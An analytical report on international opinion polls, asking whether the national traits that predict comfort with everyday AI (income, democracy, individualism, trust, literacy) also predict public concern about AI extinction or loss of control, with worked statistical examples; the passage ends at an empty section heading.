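# Do the cultural predictors of everyday AI acceptance explain concern about catastrophic AI risk?

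## What are the two attitudes, and how can one be tested against the other?

Researchers have tried to explain why views of artificial intelligence differ so much between countries, using national income, culture, political system and trust in institutions. Most of this work deals with AI in ordinary life, such as chatbots, translation apps and software that sorts job applications. Far fewer polls cover the possibility that AI could escape human control or kill everyone. The findings about everyday AI may not apply to catastrophic risk, since people in a country that likes its chatbots could still worry about catastrophe. Survey data can test whether they apply, though the data are thin. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, and describes the Global South as "starkly underrepresented"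 in it.

Everyday acceptance is comfort with, trust in or enthusiasm for AI products and uses that exist now. In a typical survey item, respondents say whether they agree that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. According to *The 2026 AI Index Report*, Stanford HAI's yearly compilation of AI statistics, 59% of respondents worldwide agreed in 2025, up from 55% in 2024.

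Catastrophic concern is the belief or worry that AI could cause human extinction, escape human control or do harm on a comparable scale. The polling company Ipsos asks about this in its annual security survey, described in *Ipsos World Affairs & Security Report 2025* (Bricker, 2025). In September and October 2025 it asked 23,586 online adults in 30 countries how real they felt the threat was of an AI-based defence system "becoming a threat to humanity by breaking free of human control". On average 62% called the threat very or somewhat real, rather than not much of a real threat or not real at all. The share ranged from 51% in Germany and Sweden to 79% in Indonesia. A year later the average was 66% (Ipsos, 2026).

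The Ipsos wording covers only military AI systems, and the general question for the whole list of threats is limited to the next twelve months. Someone who expects a civilian AI system to escape its controls in 2035 could honestly answer "not much of a real threat". The wording that Ipsos prints beside the country figures for AI leaves out the twelve-month limit, so it is hard to be sure how many respondents had it in mind.

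Catastrophic concern is also not simply the absence of everyday acceptance, and neither is ordinary nervousness about AI products. Stanford HAI reports that the share of people whom these products make nervous rose to 52% in 2025, and the share seeing more benefits rose in the same year. Nervousness rose most sharply in India, by 14 percentage points. Over roughly the same period, Bricker's figures show a 15-point fall in the share of Indians who called an escaped AI defence system a real threat. Nervousness about AI products and concern about a catastrophe therefore moved in opposite directions in one country within about a year. Neither publisher makes this comparison, and the fall may have little to do with AI, since Indian concern about hacking and disinformation also fell, by 15 and 16 points.

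### Possible, likely, worrying, urgent

Concern about catastrophic AI risk can mean thinking an AI catastrophe is possible, thinking it is likely, worrying about it, or ranking it above other problems. News reports tend to treat all of these as the same fear.

Ana, an invented respondent, is a bookkeeper who drafts most of her letters with a chatbot and would readily agree that AI brings more benefits than drawbacks. She is sure that an AI system could escape human control, because software does strange things, but she puts the chance of it happening in the next twenty years at perhaps 3%. She doesn't really worry about it, and she ranks it well below rents and hospital waiting times among the country's problems. Ana scores high on possibility and low on likelihood, worry and priority. If she had two small children and that 3% horrified her, her worry would move from the bottom of the scale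 to the top, even though her estimate of the odds stayed the same.

Whether Ana counts as "concerned" depends on the pollster. Ipsos would quite possibly record her as seeing a somewhat real threat, since "real" means something between possible and likely. To measure likelihood alone, a pollster has to specify an event and a date. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, did this in a survey of people who work in national security, reported in *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. It found that 33% expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control, and 40% gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more by 2050. Those respondents are not the general public, but this form of question is useful because it separates likelihood from importance. A person who answers "5%" thinks the catastrophe very unlikely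 but may still consider it the most important issue in the world.

Questions about worry produce higher figures. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of American adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Ana might say she was "not so concerned" if she had no children, but she would be among the 38% who were very concerned if she had them.

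Priority is the hardest to measure, because pollsters usually let people call everything important. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 American adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting the country's workforce. Because people rated these goals rather than ranking them, the results don't show which one they would give up first.

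A list of threats with the same answer scale gets a little closer. In the 2025 results from Ipsos, AI breaking free of control (62%) came below hacking (77%), a nuclear, biological or chemical attack (72%), natural disasters (67%) and terrorism (66%). The cleanest method is to force a choice. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52% picked humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% picked autonomous AI agents doing the harm. So 73% of a sample can be concerned about human survival while only a third put AI acting by itself ahead of AI in the wrong hands. (The two figures don't conflict. Someone may think human misuse is the thing that threatens survival.)

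All of these questions are about thoughts and feelings. Dreksler and colleagues divide an attitude into thinking, feeling and acting, which need not agree, and they found that the vast majority of survey questions on AI are about thinking. A correlation between everyday acceptance and concern may therefore depend on which part of concern a survey measures.

Ana is not a freak, either. In the Quinnipiac University Poll sample, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives and 73% were concerned about human survival. The two shares add up to 107%, so at least 7% of the sample must hold both views. The true overlap could be anything from there up to 34%. (This is arithmetic on the published totals, not a result that Quinnipiac reports.)

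### Three possible answers

A predictor is a variable that correlates with an attitude. The example here is national income, since people in richer countries tend to be less favourable towards AI products. If income predicts everyday acceptance, it could relate to catastrophic concern in three ways.

The cultural predictors of everyday AI acceptance could predict concern about catastrophic risk with the sign reversed. Liking AI and fearing it would then be opposite ends of one scale, and whatever makes people in a country more comfortable with AI products would also make them less worried about losing control of AI. People in rich countries would be less comfortable and more worried than people in poor countries. A chart of countries with comfort on the horizontal axis and concern on the vertical axis would show a downward slope.

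Alternatively, income could predict concern with the same sign as it predicts acceptance, so that people in poorer countries are both more comfortable with AI products and more worried about losing control of AI. This could happen if people differ in how seriously they take AI. Someone who expects it to transform the economy has reason to expect both large benefits and large dangers, while someone who thinks it is mostly hype expects neither. People in some countries may also be more likely to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. Either mechanism would produce a positive correlation between acceptance and concern across countries.

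The remaining possibility is that concern has different predictors. A country's income or individualism would then predict much about its comfort with AI but almost nothing about its fear of catastrophe. That fear might depend on recent news, a war in a neighboring country, or the general threat level, meaning how readily people in a country call any danger real. A chart of income against concern would show no clear pattern across countries.

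Income might predict comfort and concern in the same direction while trust in government predicts them in opposite directions. These effects could cancel out, leaving no visible link between the two attitudes even though both variables matter for each. Each predictor therefore has to be checked separately, because plotting one attitude against the other could miss these effects.

Checking the predictors alone isn't enough either, for a reason that comes out of the mathematics of correlation. The correlation coefficient, *r*, runs from −1 (a perfect downhill line) through 0 (no straight-line link) to +1 (a perfect uphill line). Suppose a predictor has correlation *a* with comfort and *b* with concern. The correlation between comfort and concern can then lie anywhere in the range

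*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

If income correlates at 0.5 with both attitudes, which most social scientists would consider a respectable result, the correlation between the attitudes could be anywhere in the range 0.25 ± 0.75, or −0.5 to +1. Comfort and concern could both rise with income and still be negatively correlated with each other. The range is narrow only when the correlations with income are strong. If both are 0.8, it runs from 0.28 to 1.

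"Different predictors" is also the easiest answer to reach by mistake. With 30 countries, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.36 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual test. A true correlation of 0.3 would fail that test more often than not, so a weak correlation across 30 countries is poor evidence that no link exists.

### Averages and persons

Most of the available figures are national averages, which limits the conclusions they can support. A correlation between national averages can differ from the correlation among people within a country, and can even have the opposite sign.

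Here is an invented case with three countries and 100 respondents in each.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable with AI products | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| … of whom worried about losing control | 9 | 25 | 49 |
| Not comfortable with AI products | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| … of whom worried about losing control | 35 | 35 | 27 |
| Worried, whole country | 44 | 60 | 76 |

The three countries' average comfort scores are 30, 50 and 70, with a mean of 50, so their deviations from the mean are −20, 0 and +20. Their average worry scores are 44, 60 and 76, with a mean of 60, so the deviations are −16, 0 and +16. Multiplying each country's two deviations and adding the products gives 320 + 0 + 320 = 640. The correlation, *r*, is this total divided by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together, √(800 × 512), which is also 640, so *r* is +1. In countries where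 people are more comfortable with AI products, people also worry more about losing control of AI.

Within each country, comfortable people are 20 percentage points less likely to worry than uncomfortable people, even though the link across countries is positive. In country A, 9 of the 30 comfortable respondents worry (30%), compared with 35 of the 70 uncomfortable ones (50%). The shares are 50% and 70% in B, and 70% and 90% in C. The correlation between individuals is about −0.2 in each country. The link is still negative when all 300 respondents are pooled, as 83 of the 150 comfortable people worry, compared with 97 of the 150 uncomfortable ones.

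In the table, something about living in C rather than A adds 40 points to everyone's worry, whether or not they like AI products, and C also has more people who like them. National averages therefore reflect the difference between countries and not how liking AI relates to worry within each one. Inferring a link between individuals from a link between averages is called the ecological fallacy. The reverse inference is just as unsafe. If a survey found that American AI enthusiasts worry less about catastrophe, it would not follow that enthusiastic countries worry less.

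The title question can be asked about countries or about individuals. National income and culture scores apply to the country version. Settling it for individuals requires answers from the same people about both their acceptance of everyday AI and their concern about catastrophic AI risk.

### Culture scores, and why a predictor is not yet an explanation

A national culture score is an average too. Researchers ask people in many countries about values, work or family life, average the answers by country and combine several averages into one number. The best-known scores come from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, who used questionnaires that IBM employees filled in around 1970. His individualism score is meant to measure how far a culture puts the person before the group. He based it on what employees wanted from a job, for example whether they cared more about time for their private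 life or about training and good physical conditions. His uncertainty avoidance score is meant to measure how uneasy a culture is with ambiguous or unknown situations. It combines how often employees felt nervous or tense at work, whether they thought one should ever break company rules, and how long they meant to stay.

Uncertainty avoidance scores are based partly on how nervous people say they are, so a link between a country's score and its nervousness about AI may partly reflect people who report nervousness on one questionnaire also reporting it on another. And because everyone in a country receives the same score, the score can't explain why one Swede worries about AI and another doesn't.

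Rich countries also tend to be individualist, with older populations and longer experience of the internet. With 30 countries, it is very hard to separate the effects of these factors, and any one of them may predict an attitude only because it is correlated with another. To explain an attitude, a researcher would need to show how the predictor affects it, for instance that higher income changes what people use AI for, which in turn changes how they feel about it.

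Changes over time offer a further check. The average for an AI defence system escaping control rose from 62% in Bricker's report to 66% in the 2026 Ipsos survey. Culture may help to explain why Indonesia's figure is higher than Sweden's, but national culture scores hardly change from one year to the next, so they cannot explain a four-point rise in a year.

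## Which features of a country predict comfort with everyday AI?

People in Southeast Asia and in many poorer countries tend to like AI products, while people in North America and Western Europe are more wary of them. Most international polls show this pattern, though their estimates of how much people like AI overall differ.

The worldwide figure of 59% who see more benefits than drawbacks comes from the AI Monitor, a yearly Ipsos survey of online adults in about 30 countries. Answers vary widely by country. In 2024, 83% of Chinese respondents, 80% of Indonesians and 77% of Thais saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 40% of Canadians, 39% of Americans and 36% of the Dutch. The ranking has changed little since. Stanford HAI describes Southeast Asian countries as "consistently the most optimistic" in surveys between 2024 and 2026.

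The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found more pessimism about AI. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that in Pew's survey of 37 countries, concern about AI was especially widespread in high-income countries and had grown in some places. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) ranks the United States as the third most pessimistic country about AI's effect on employment, with 71% expecting fewer jobs. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with only 16% in South Korea.

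Gallup also surveyed 37 countries in 2026, in partnership with Microsoft, and its results look much more positive than Pew's. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37. In 25 countries, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. Yet Gallup found the same regional divide as Pew. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) notes high levels of worry in Western countries. People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026).

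### Why Pew looks gloomier than Gallup

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the questions. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of American adults were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Gallup tested a similar question and dropped it. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) describes trial interviews in which 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom had to say whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried. Many resisted the choice. One Indian woman said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A South African man was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee, but also said, "This thing is gonna kill us". Gallup's final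 questionnaire has separate yes/no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry, so respondents can report mixed feelings.

Separate questions make a country look more positive, because someone who is mostly worried can still report a good feeling. Pew's 2025 results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. If everyone in the 42% reported one positive and one negative feeling to Gallup, 58% of people would report a positive feeling and 76% a negative one. For positive feelings to be more common, more than half of the "more concerned" group would also have to report one, even if nobody in the excited group reported anything negative. That could well happen, since Gallup asks about several feelings, but it would be a large effect for one change in wording. This calculation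 treats Pew's medians as if they described one country, and neither pollster has published it.

Other differences between the two surveys shift the results in the same direction. Pew asks about the *increased* use of AI, which people may feel is imposed on them. Gallup explains AI using the examples of writing text, making images and answering questions, and names tools that people in each country know. These are mostly things people choose to use. Gallup also skips the attitude questions for anyone who has never heard of AI, and in Pew's 2025 survey a median of 14% had heard nothing about it.

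The level of comfort also depends heavily on the subject of the question. Lippert's headline result is about jobs, and Gallup's respondents were less optimistic about their country than about their own lives. Majorities expected a good effect on daily life in 25 countries, but on the country as a whole in only 18. The differences between countries are more solid, because two pollsters with quite different questions both find more worry in rich or Western countries.

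### National income and education

The income gap is clearest in a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, run by University of Melbourne researchers and the accounting firm KPMG in late 2024 and early 2025. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 39% of people in advanced economies trust AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging economies. Worry is the dominant emotion in many advanced economies, while optimism dominates in emerging ones. A smaller poll by the firm Public First, covering 18,000 people in 15 countries, found a similar pattern. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the United States and Canada had the most negative balance of views on whether AI would make society better.

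The title of *WEIRD?* (Howell, 2025) is psychologists' acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Howell used regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one or more predictors, to relate measures of those five traits to the results of a 2023 Ipsos survey in 31 countries. In countries with more education and higher income per head, people were consistently less likely to say they understood AI, to be willing to trust it and to expect it to change things. Positive views were also less common in more "Western" countries and those with more developed democratic institutions.

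Well-educated countries are warier of AI, but the pattern reverses among individuals. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found that people with less education were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited. Assuming that the country pattern holds for individuals would therefore be an ecological fallacy. Howell and Pew used different questions and samples, but the reversal still makes it hard to believe that schooling itself turns people against AI. More likely, countries with a lot of schooling differ from the rest in some other way that affects everyone in them.

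Income could be that further difference. In a country short of doctors and teachers, an AI adviser may not replace anyone, while an accountant in Toronto may see AI as a competitor. Consistent with this, Southern (2026), in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, reports that people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income ones to expect job losses. But there are some large exceptions. Brazil is much poorer than Italy or Australia but about as concerned, and South Korea is rich but hardly concerned.

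Howell offers a different explanation, based on institutions. People in WEIRD societies rely on governments to make dealings with strangers safe, whereas people elsewhere rely more on family, friends and close contacts. The presence or absence of AI regulation might therefore shape how safe people in WEIRD societies think AI is, whether or not the rules work. Howell also considers the possibility that people who live with corrupt or erratic officials prefer an algorithm. All these explanations are plausible, and we can't tell from 31 national averages which is right.

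### Democracy

*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) is the most detailed test of political systems as a predictor. It uses the Melbourne survey's 47 country averages to study three attitudes. Acceptance comes from a single question about how far people accept or approve of the use of AI. Perceived trustworthiness combines nine questions, such as whether AI systems give accurate output and are safe to use. Trust combines seven, including whether people would rely on what an AI system tells them or share information about themselves with it.

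More democratic countries scored lower on all three attitudes. The measure of democracy was the Democracy Index, in which the research firm Economist Intelligence Unit scores countries from 0 to 10 on elections, civil liberties, political culture and similar matters. Taken alone, the index accounts for 49% of the variation between countries in acceptance, 60% in perceived trustworthiness and 47% in trust. The correlations, calculated from these published shares, are about −0.70, −0.77 and −0.69, which are very strong for 47 countries.

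Democratic countries also tend to be rich, so the next regressions added controls, which are other variables held constant. One set covered the share of women, average age, four levels of education and income per head. The other covered AI literacy, meaning how much people said they knew about AI, how capable they felt of using it, and whether they had received any training. The table gives the change in each attitude associated with one extra point on the Democracy Index.

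| Variables held constant | Acceptance | Perceived trustworthiness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.133 | −0.173 | −0.179 |
| Population and income | −0.066 | −0.104 | −0.093 |
| AI literacy | −0.034 | −0.068 | −0.051 |
| All of these | −0.046 | −0.068 | −0.044 |

With all the variables included, the link with democracy shrinks by about 60% to 75%. It stays statistically significant for acceptance and perceived trustworthiness but not for trust. The remaining link is small. Kiss and Rosa-García calculate that a five-point rise on the index, which would move a country from a hybrid regime or flawed democracy towards full democracy, goes with a fall of about 0.2 to 0.3 points on 1-to-7 scales. The full set of variables explains 92% of the variation in acceptance, and a rough calculation from the democracy coefficient and its margin of error suggests that democracy adds only about 1.5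 percentage points of that.

The small final figure could understate the role of democracy, though. If living in a democracy makes people sceptical of AI, and sceptical people don't sign up for AI training, then holding training constant removes part of democracy's effect. The figure could also overstate democracy's role, since some unmeasured feature of democratic countries could account for the whole link.

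The result is otherwise fairly robust. It held when Kiss and Rosa-García left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, whose unusual scores might have driven it. It also held with two other democracy indices, and with democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom could have affected politics. Democracy also helps to explain the gap between emerging and other economies, since adding the democracy index cut that gap by 35–40%.

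Kiss and Rosa-García draw on existing theories to explain why democracy might matter. People who are used to unexplained decisions from officials may mind less when a machine gives no explanation. They may also defer more to authority, or defend whatever institutions they live under. Comparing national averages doesn't test any of these explanations. Another possible explanation is that people in authoritarian states are careful about what they write in a questionnaire, especially about a technology their government promotes.

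### Individualism

Individualism is the cultural trait most relevant here, but there is surprisingly little direct evidence on it. Kiss and Rosa-García added countries' scores on the Minkov–Kaasa index of individualism and collectivism, a newer measure than Hofstede's, to their analysis. Democracy was still significantly associated with lower acceptance of AI and lower perceived trustworthiness, so individualism does not seem to account for that link.

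That result shows only whether democracy still matters once individualism is held constant, which leaves open how much individualism itself matters. Some countries also have no Minkov–Kaasa score, and Kiss and Rosa-García point out that these countries are not a random subset. Howell's finding on "Westernness" suggests that people in individualist countries are less comfortable with AI, but Westernness covers much more than individualism. Neither set of regressions includes uncertainty avoidance, the other culture score one might expect to matter.

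### Trust in government and other kinds of trust

Trust in government to regulate AI goes with more comfort with AI, whereas higher income and democracy go with less. Stanford HAI finds that the Southeast Asian countries that are most optimistic about AI also trust their own governments most to regulate it. Pew Research Center found a similar link among individuals in 2025, with people who were keener on AI having more trust in their own country to regulate it. It's hard to know whether trust leads to optimism or the reverse, because someone who sees little danger in AI has little reason to doubt that the government can handle it.

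*Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) examines trust in institutions more generally, using a Pew survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies from 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT. The share who thought AI was good for society ranged from 43.4% to 84.5% across economies. Trust in institutions was associated with opinions of AI fairly consistently across economies, but the effect was small. Sex, age, education, religiousness and science news also had small effects. All the predictors together explained 14% to 19% of the variation between people, and the economy a person lived in explained only 5% to 7%.

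One can infer rather little about a person's view of AI from their country, even though the most and least favourable economies are 41 points apart and Kiss and Rosa-García could explain 92% of the variation between national averages. Averaging removes nearly all the disagreement among people in the same country. If 65% of people say yes to a yes/no question, the total variance among individuals is 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23. If national averages typically lie 11 points from the overall average, the variance between countries is 0.11², or about 0.012, which is roughly 5% of the total. (This illustration uses the published average and is not part of Rice and Wu's analysis.)

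A study of how far people would let AI take over human roles shows how much a country can still matter. Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, analysed answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries, collected in the summer of 2023 for a digital wellbeing programme at a Saudi cultural centre. Respondents said how far they agreed that they would talk through a minor mental health problem with a chatbot, let an AI teacher teach their child, let an AI doctor diagnose them, and use an AI companion. The companion was the most popular, followed by the mental health adviser, the teacher and the doctor. (The question described a companion that would "support me in day-to-day tasks", which sounds more like an assistant than a friend, so its first place is not very startling.)

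Trust in information found online was the strongest predictor for all four roles. Optimism about one's own future and satisfaction with life were weaker predictors. Anxiety was a predictor only for teaching and mental health, and loneliness was weakly linked to wanting an AI companion. Women were less willing than men to hand any of the roles to AI, especially in medicine and education.

After Yankouskaya and colleagues adjusted for these personal traits, countries still differed by nearly 30 percentage points in baseline willingness. Two people with the same trust in online information, optimism and anxiety could differ that much in their likely answer because they live in different countries. The researchers take this as evidence that national context has its own influence. But the gap can't be attributed to culture alone, because their model doesn't adjust for a country's income or political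 system. Wealth, democracy, regulation and habits of answering surveys could all contribute to it.

### Age and AI literacy

Pew's 2025 survey found that older adults are more likely than younger ones to be more concerned than excited about AI, and rich countries have older populations. Age could therefore explain some of the gap between rich and poor countries, but probably not much. If people over 50 were 15 points less comfortable with AI than younger people, and their share of the population were 20 points higher in one country than in another, age alone would produce a gap of 3 points (0.20 × 15). The gap in trust between advanced and emerging economies is 18 points. Besides, many young people are nervous about AI as well as excited.

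AI literacy looks at first like the best predictor. In Kiss and Rosa-García's regressions, adding the three literacy measures to the democracy score raised the explained share of the variation in acceptance from 49% to 88%. Melbourne Business School also reports more AI training and higher AI literacy in emerging economies than in advanced ones, so literacy could help explain why people in emerging economies are more comfortable with AI.

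This result calls for caution because people rated their own AI literacy in the same questionnaire that measured their attitudes. Someone who is keen on AI may well overrate their knowledge of it, and someone who tends to agree with survey statements will score high on both literacy and attitudes.

The other reason is that the Melbourne survey used online panels, which in poorer countries miss people without good internet access. Pew finds that infrequent internet users are more likely to be mainly concerned about AI, so panels may make poorer countries look both more skilled and more comfortable than they are. Gallup's results on familiarity with AI are very different. ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026) reports that an average of 57% of people across the 37 countries had never used AI, and that wealthy countries with many daily users feared more for the future.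 If familiarity made whole countries comfortable, those countries should be among the most relaxed.

The sampling problem doesn't fully explain the income gap. Pew and Gallup, which interview many people in poorer countries face to face or by telephone, also find more worry in rich or Western countries.

### How far the predictors overlap

Hofstede found a correlation of about 0.8 between his individualism scores and national income per head.

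The figures in Kiss and Rosa-García make it possible to estimate the overlap for democracy. A regression gives each coefficient a standard error, which measures how uncertain it is. With democracy as the only predictor of acceptance, the standard error was 0.021. Adding the population and income variables cut the unexplained variation from 52% to 22%, which on its own should have brought the standard error down to about 0.015. It rose to 0.029 instead, because the new variables overlap with democracy and make its separate role harder to pin down. The share of the variation in democracy scores that the other variables can predict is then about 1 − (0.015 / 0.029)², or 73%. The same calculation gives 78% from the figures for perceived trustworthiness and 76% from those for trust. (These are estimates worked out from the published table, and rough ones, because the formula assumes a simpler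 kind of standard error than the one in the paper.)

If democracy shares about three quarters of its variation with income, education and the other predictors, only the remaining quarter can help distinguish its association with comfort from theirs. For this purpose, the 47 countries are only about as informative as a dozen countries with unrelated predictors would be. Individualism is probably no easier to separate from income than democracy is.

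The most informative countries are those where wealth, democracy and individualism don't all occur together, such as the Gulf states, which are rich but not democratic, and rich Asian democracies with less individualist cultures. South Korea's low level of concern suggests that wealth and democracy are not enough to make a country wary of AI. But with only a handful of exceptions, we can't tell whether Korea is less concerned because it is less individualist or because of something else, such as its electronics industry. The same overlap between these variables will complicate any attempt to use them to predict worry about losing control of AI.

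| Predictor | Link with comfort | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| National income | Lower in richer countries | Strong, with exceptions such as South Korea and Brazil |
| Education | Lower in more educated countries, but higher among more educated people | Consistent across countries; hard to separate from income |
| Democracy | Lower in more democratic countries | Strong alone (*r* about −0.7), modest after controls |
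| Individualism | Probably lower in individualist countries | Uncertain; few direct tests |
| Trust in government | Higher where trust is higher | Visible between countries; small among individuals for trust in institutions |
| Age | Lower among older people | Probably too small to explain much of the gap between countries |
| AI literacy | Higher where people rate their own literacy higher | Very strong in one online survey, but self-reported |

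## Which polls ask about extinction or loss of control in several countries?

Testing whether income, democracy or individualism also predict fear of catastrophe requires polls that put the same question about it to people in many countries, including poor and undemocratic ones. Such polls are rare. The poll with the most direct question about the destruction of humanity covers six rich Western democracies.

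### How rare the question is

Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* is an online database of 1,785 survey questions from 50 countries, with similar questions sorted into 37 groups. The largest groups deal with AI in general. One has 161 questions about how AI makes people feel and another has 124 about its risks and benefits, and each covers 37 countries. The main group on extinction or catastrophe has 13 questions, and the group on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and loss of control has 12. Each covers ten countries. Two smaller groups on extinction have eight questions between them, and neither covers more than two countries. These four groups contain 33 questions, or 1.8% of the database.

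Even these numbers may flatter the data. None of the 37 groups has fewer questions than countries, and one has exactly ten of each, so Ready Research probably counts a question again for every country where a pollster asked it. If so, the 13 questions on extinction are 13 national results. Ten countries share them, which means that at least seven of the ten have a single result. (This is a deduction from the published counts.)

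Agreement varies a lot between the groups, averaging 62% for loss of control and 49% for extinction or catastrophe. In the two smaller groups, it averages 54% for concern about extinction and 28% for perception of the risk, probably because more people worry about extinction than expect it.

Ready Research's summary gives the number of polling organisations behind each group but doesn't name them. One source is probably a 2023 survey by the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites that survey as evidence that around 60% of people worry about loss of control, which is close to the 62% in the database.

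The standard reference works don't supply the missing data. The public opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's annual report draws on surveys by Ipsos, Pew, the University of Melbourne and others, and tracks attitudes in more than 30 countries. Its table of contents has headings for jobs, AI companions, trust and regulation, but none for extinction or loss of control.

### The risk of AI destroying humanity

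In September 2026 Politico published a poll that Public First had carried out in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Vesti.az, an Azerbaijani news site, reports that 55% to 65% of respondents in each country called the risk of AI destroying humanity moderate, significant or almost certain, while 22% to 33% thought the risk very low or saw none. *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (Loupia, 2026) gives a figure of 62.3% for France and reports that only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely to see at least a moderate risk.

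The American results are available in more detail. Public First interviewed 2,064 American adults online, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% chose "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". The total is 63%, which news reports rounded up to two-thirds. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), so the remaining 15% or so presumably didn't know.

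Americans stand out more for the extreme answer than for the headline figure. On average, 12% of people in the six countries chose "almost certain". If that is a simple average of the countries, the other five must average about 11%, since (6 × 12 − 17) / 5 = 11. That is six points below the American figure. For "moderate" there is no such gap, as the American figure is 26% and the average is 25.8%. And when all three answers are added together, the United States is level with France. (These comparisons are worked out from the news reports and do not come from Politico.)

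It's also unclear what "almost certain" means here. According to the American reports, the question was whether advanced AI *could* destroy humanity. Someone who is sure that AI could become powerful enough to do this, but thinks it very unlikely to happen, might answer "almost certain" or "very low" depending on how they read the question. The Express Tribune also describes the question as being about AI "eventually" destroying humanity, so the same answer could refer to 2030 or 2300.

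The timing probably mattered too. The American interviews took place on 13–15 September. Landymore reports that a researcher had just left the AI company Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives", and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in AI development. About half of Americans thought that AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. If the story got less attention in Spain than in the United States, some of the difference between the two countries may come from that week's news rather than from lasting features of either country.

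National differences in the Politico poll are small, with about ten points between the highest and lowest countries. Within the United States, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters, a similar gap. The countries differ even less on policy. Depending on the country, 45.1% to 50.8% of people thought AI had gone far enough and wanted to slow it down ("paused" in the American reports), while 30.6% to 39.8% preferred to build more powerful models. Harris and Trump voters were 14 points apart on slowing AI down, at 58% and 44%.

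We can't learn much about predictors from six similar countries. A correlation across six countries has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.36 for 30 countries. These six also hardly differ in the things that might predict concern. If worry about extinction fell by 20 points between the poorest and richest countries in the world, and these six covered a tenth of that income range, the expected difference between the richest and poorest of them would be two points, which is smaller than the American sample's margin of error. The poll could therefore find no link with income even if a strong link existed worldwide.

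### Why national polls can't fill the gap

Many pollsters have asked about extinction in a single country, but their results can't be compared directly because their questions differ, as the American polls of 2026 show. In late September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Politico found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk. A few months earlier, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

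The highest and lowest of these figures are 46 points apart, more than four times the gap between the six countries in the Politico poll. Opinion might have changed somewhat over the summer, and registered voters differ somewhat from adults in general. But most of the difference surely comes from the questions, since people can be concerned about a threat they think is unlikely. Dreksler and colleagues warn that results in this field are "heavily dependent on question framing, sampling methods, and timing", and these polls differ in all three.

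A German poll shows how large the resulting error could be. *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), from the German digital industry's trade association Bitkom, reports that just under half of Germans feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Most Germans also saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk, and 92% wanted an emergency off switch for all AI systems. Comparing the extinction result with Quinnipiac's would suggest that Americans were around 25 points more worried than Germans. The gap was at most about eight points in the Politico poll, which asked both nations the same question, because the American figure was 63% and no country was below 55%.

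Jain's results also cast doubt on whether people who think extinction is likely actively worry much about it. Only 6% of the voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% thought extinction likely without naming AI. A rough calculation from these rounded figures suggests that about 2% did both. Roughly one in 14 voters who thought extinction likely therefore put AI among their top issues, hardly more than among voters in general. A country could have many people who think extinction is likely and still have very few for whom it matters when they vote.

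### Loss of control in more countries

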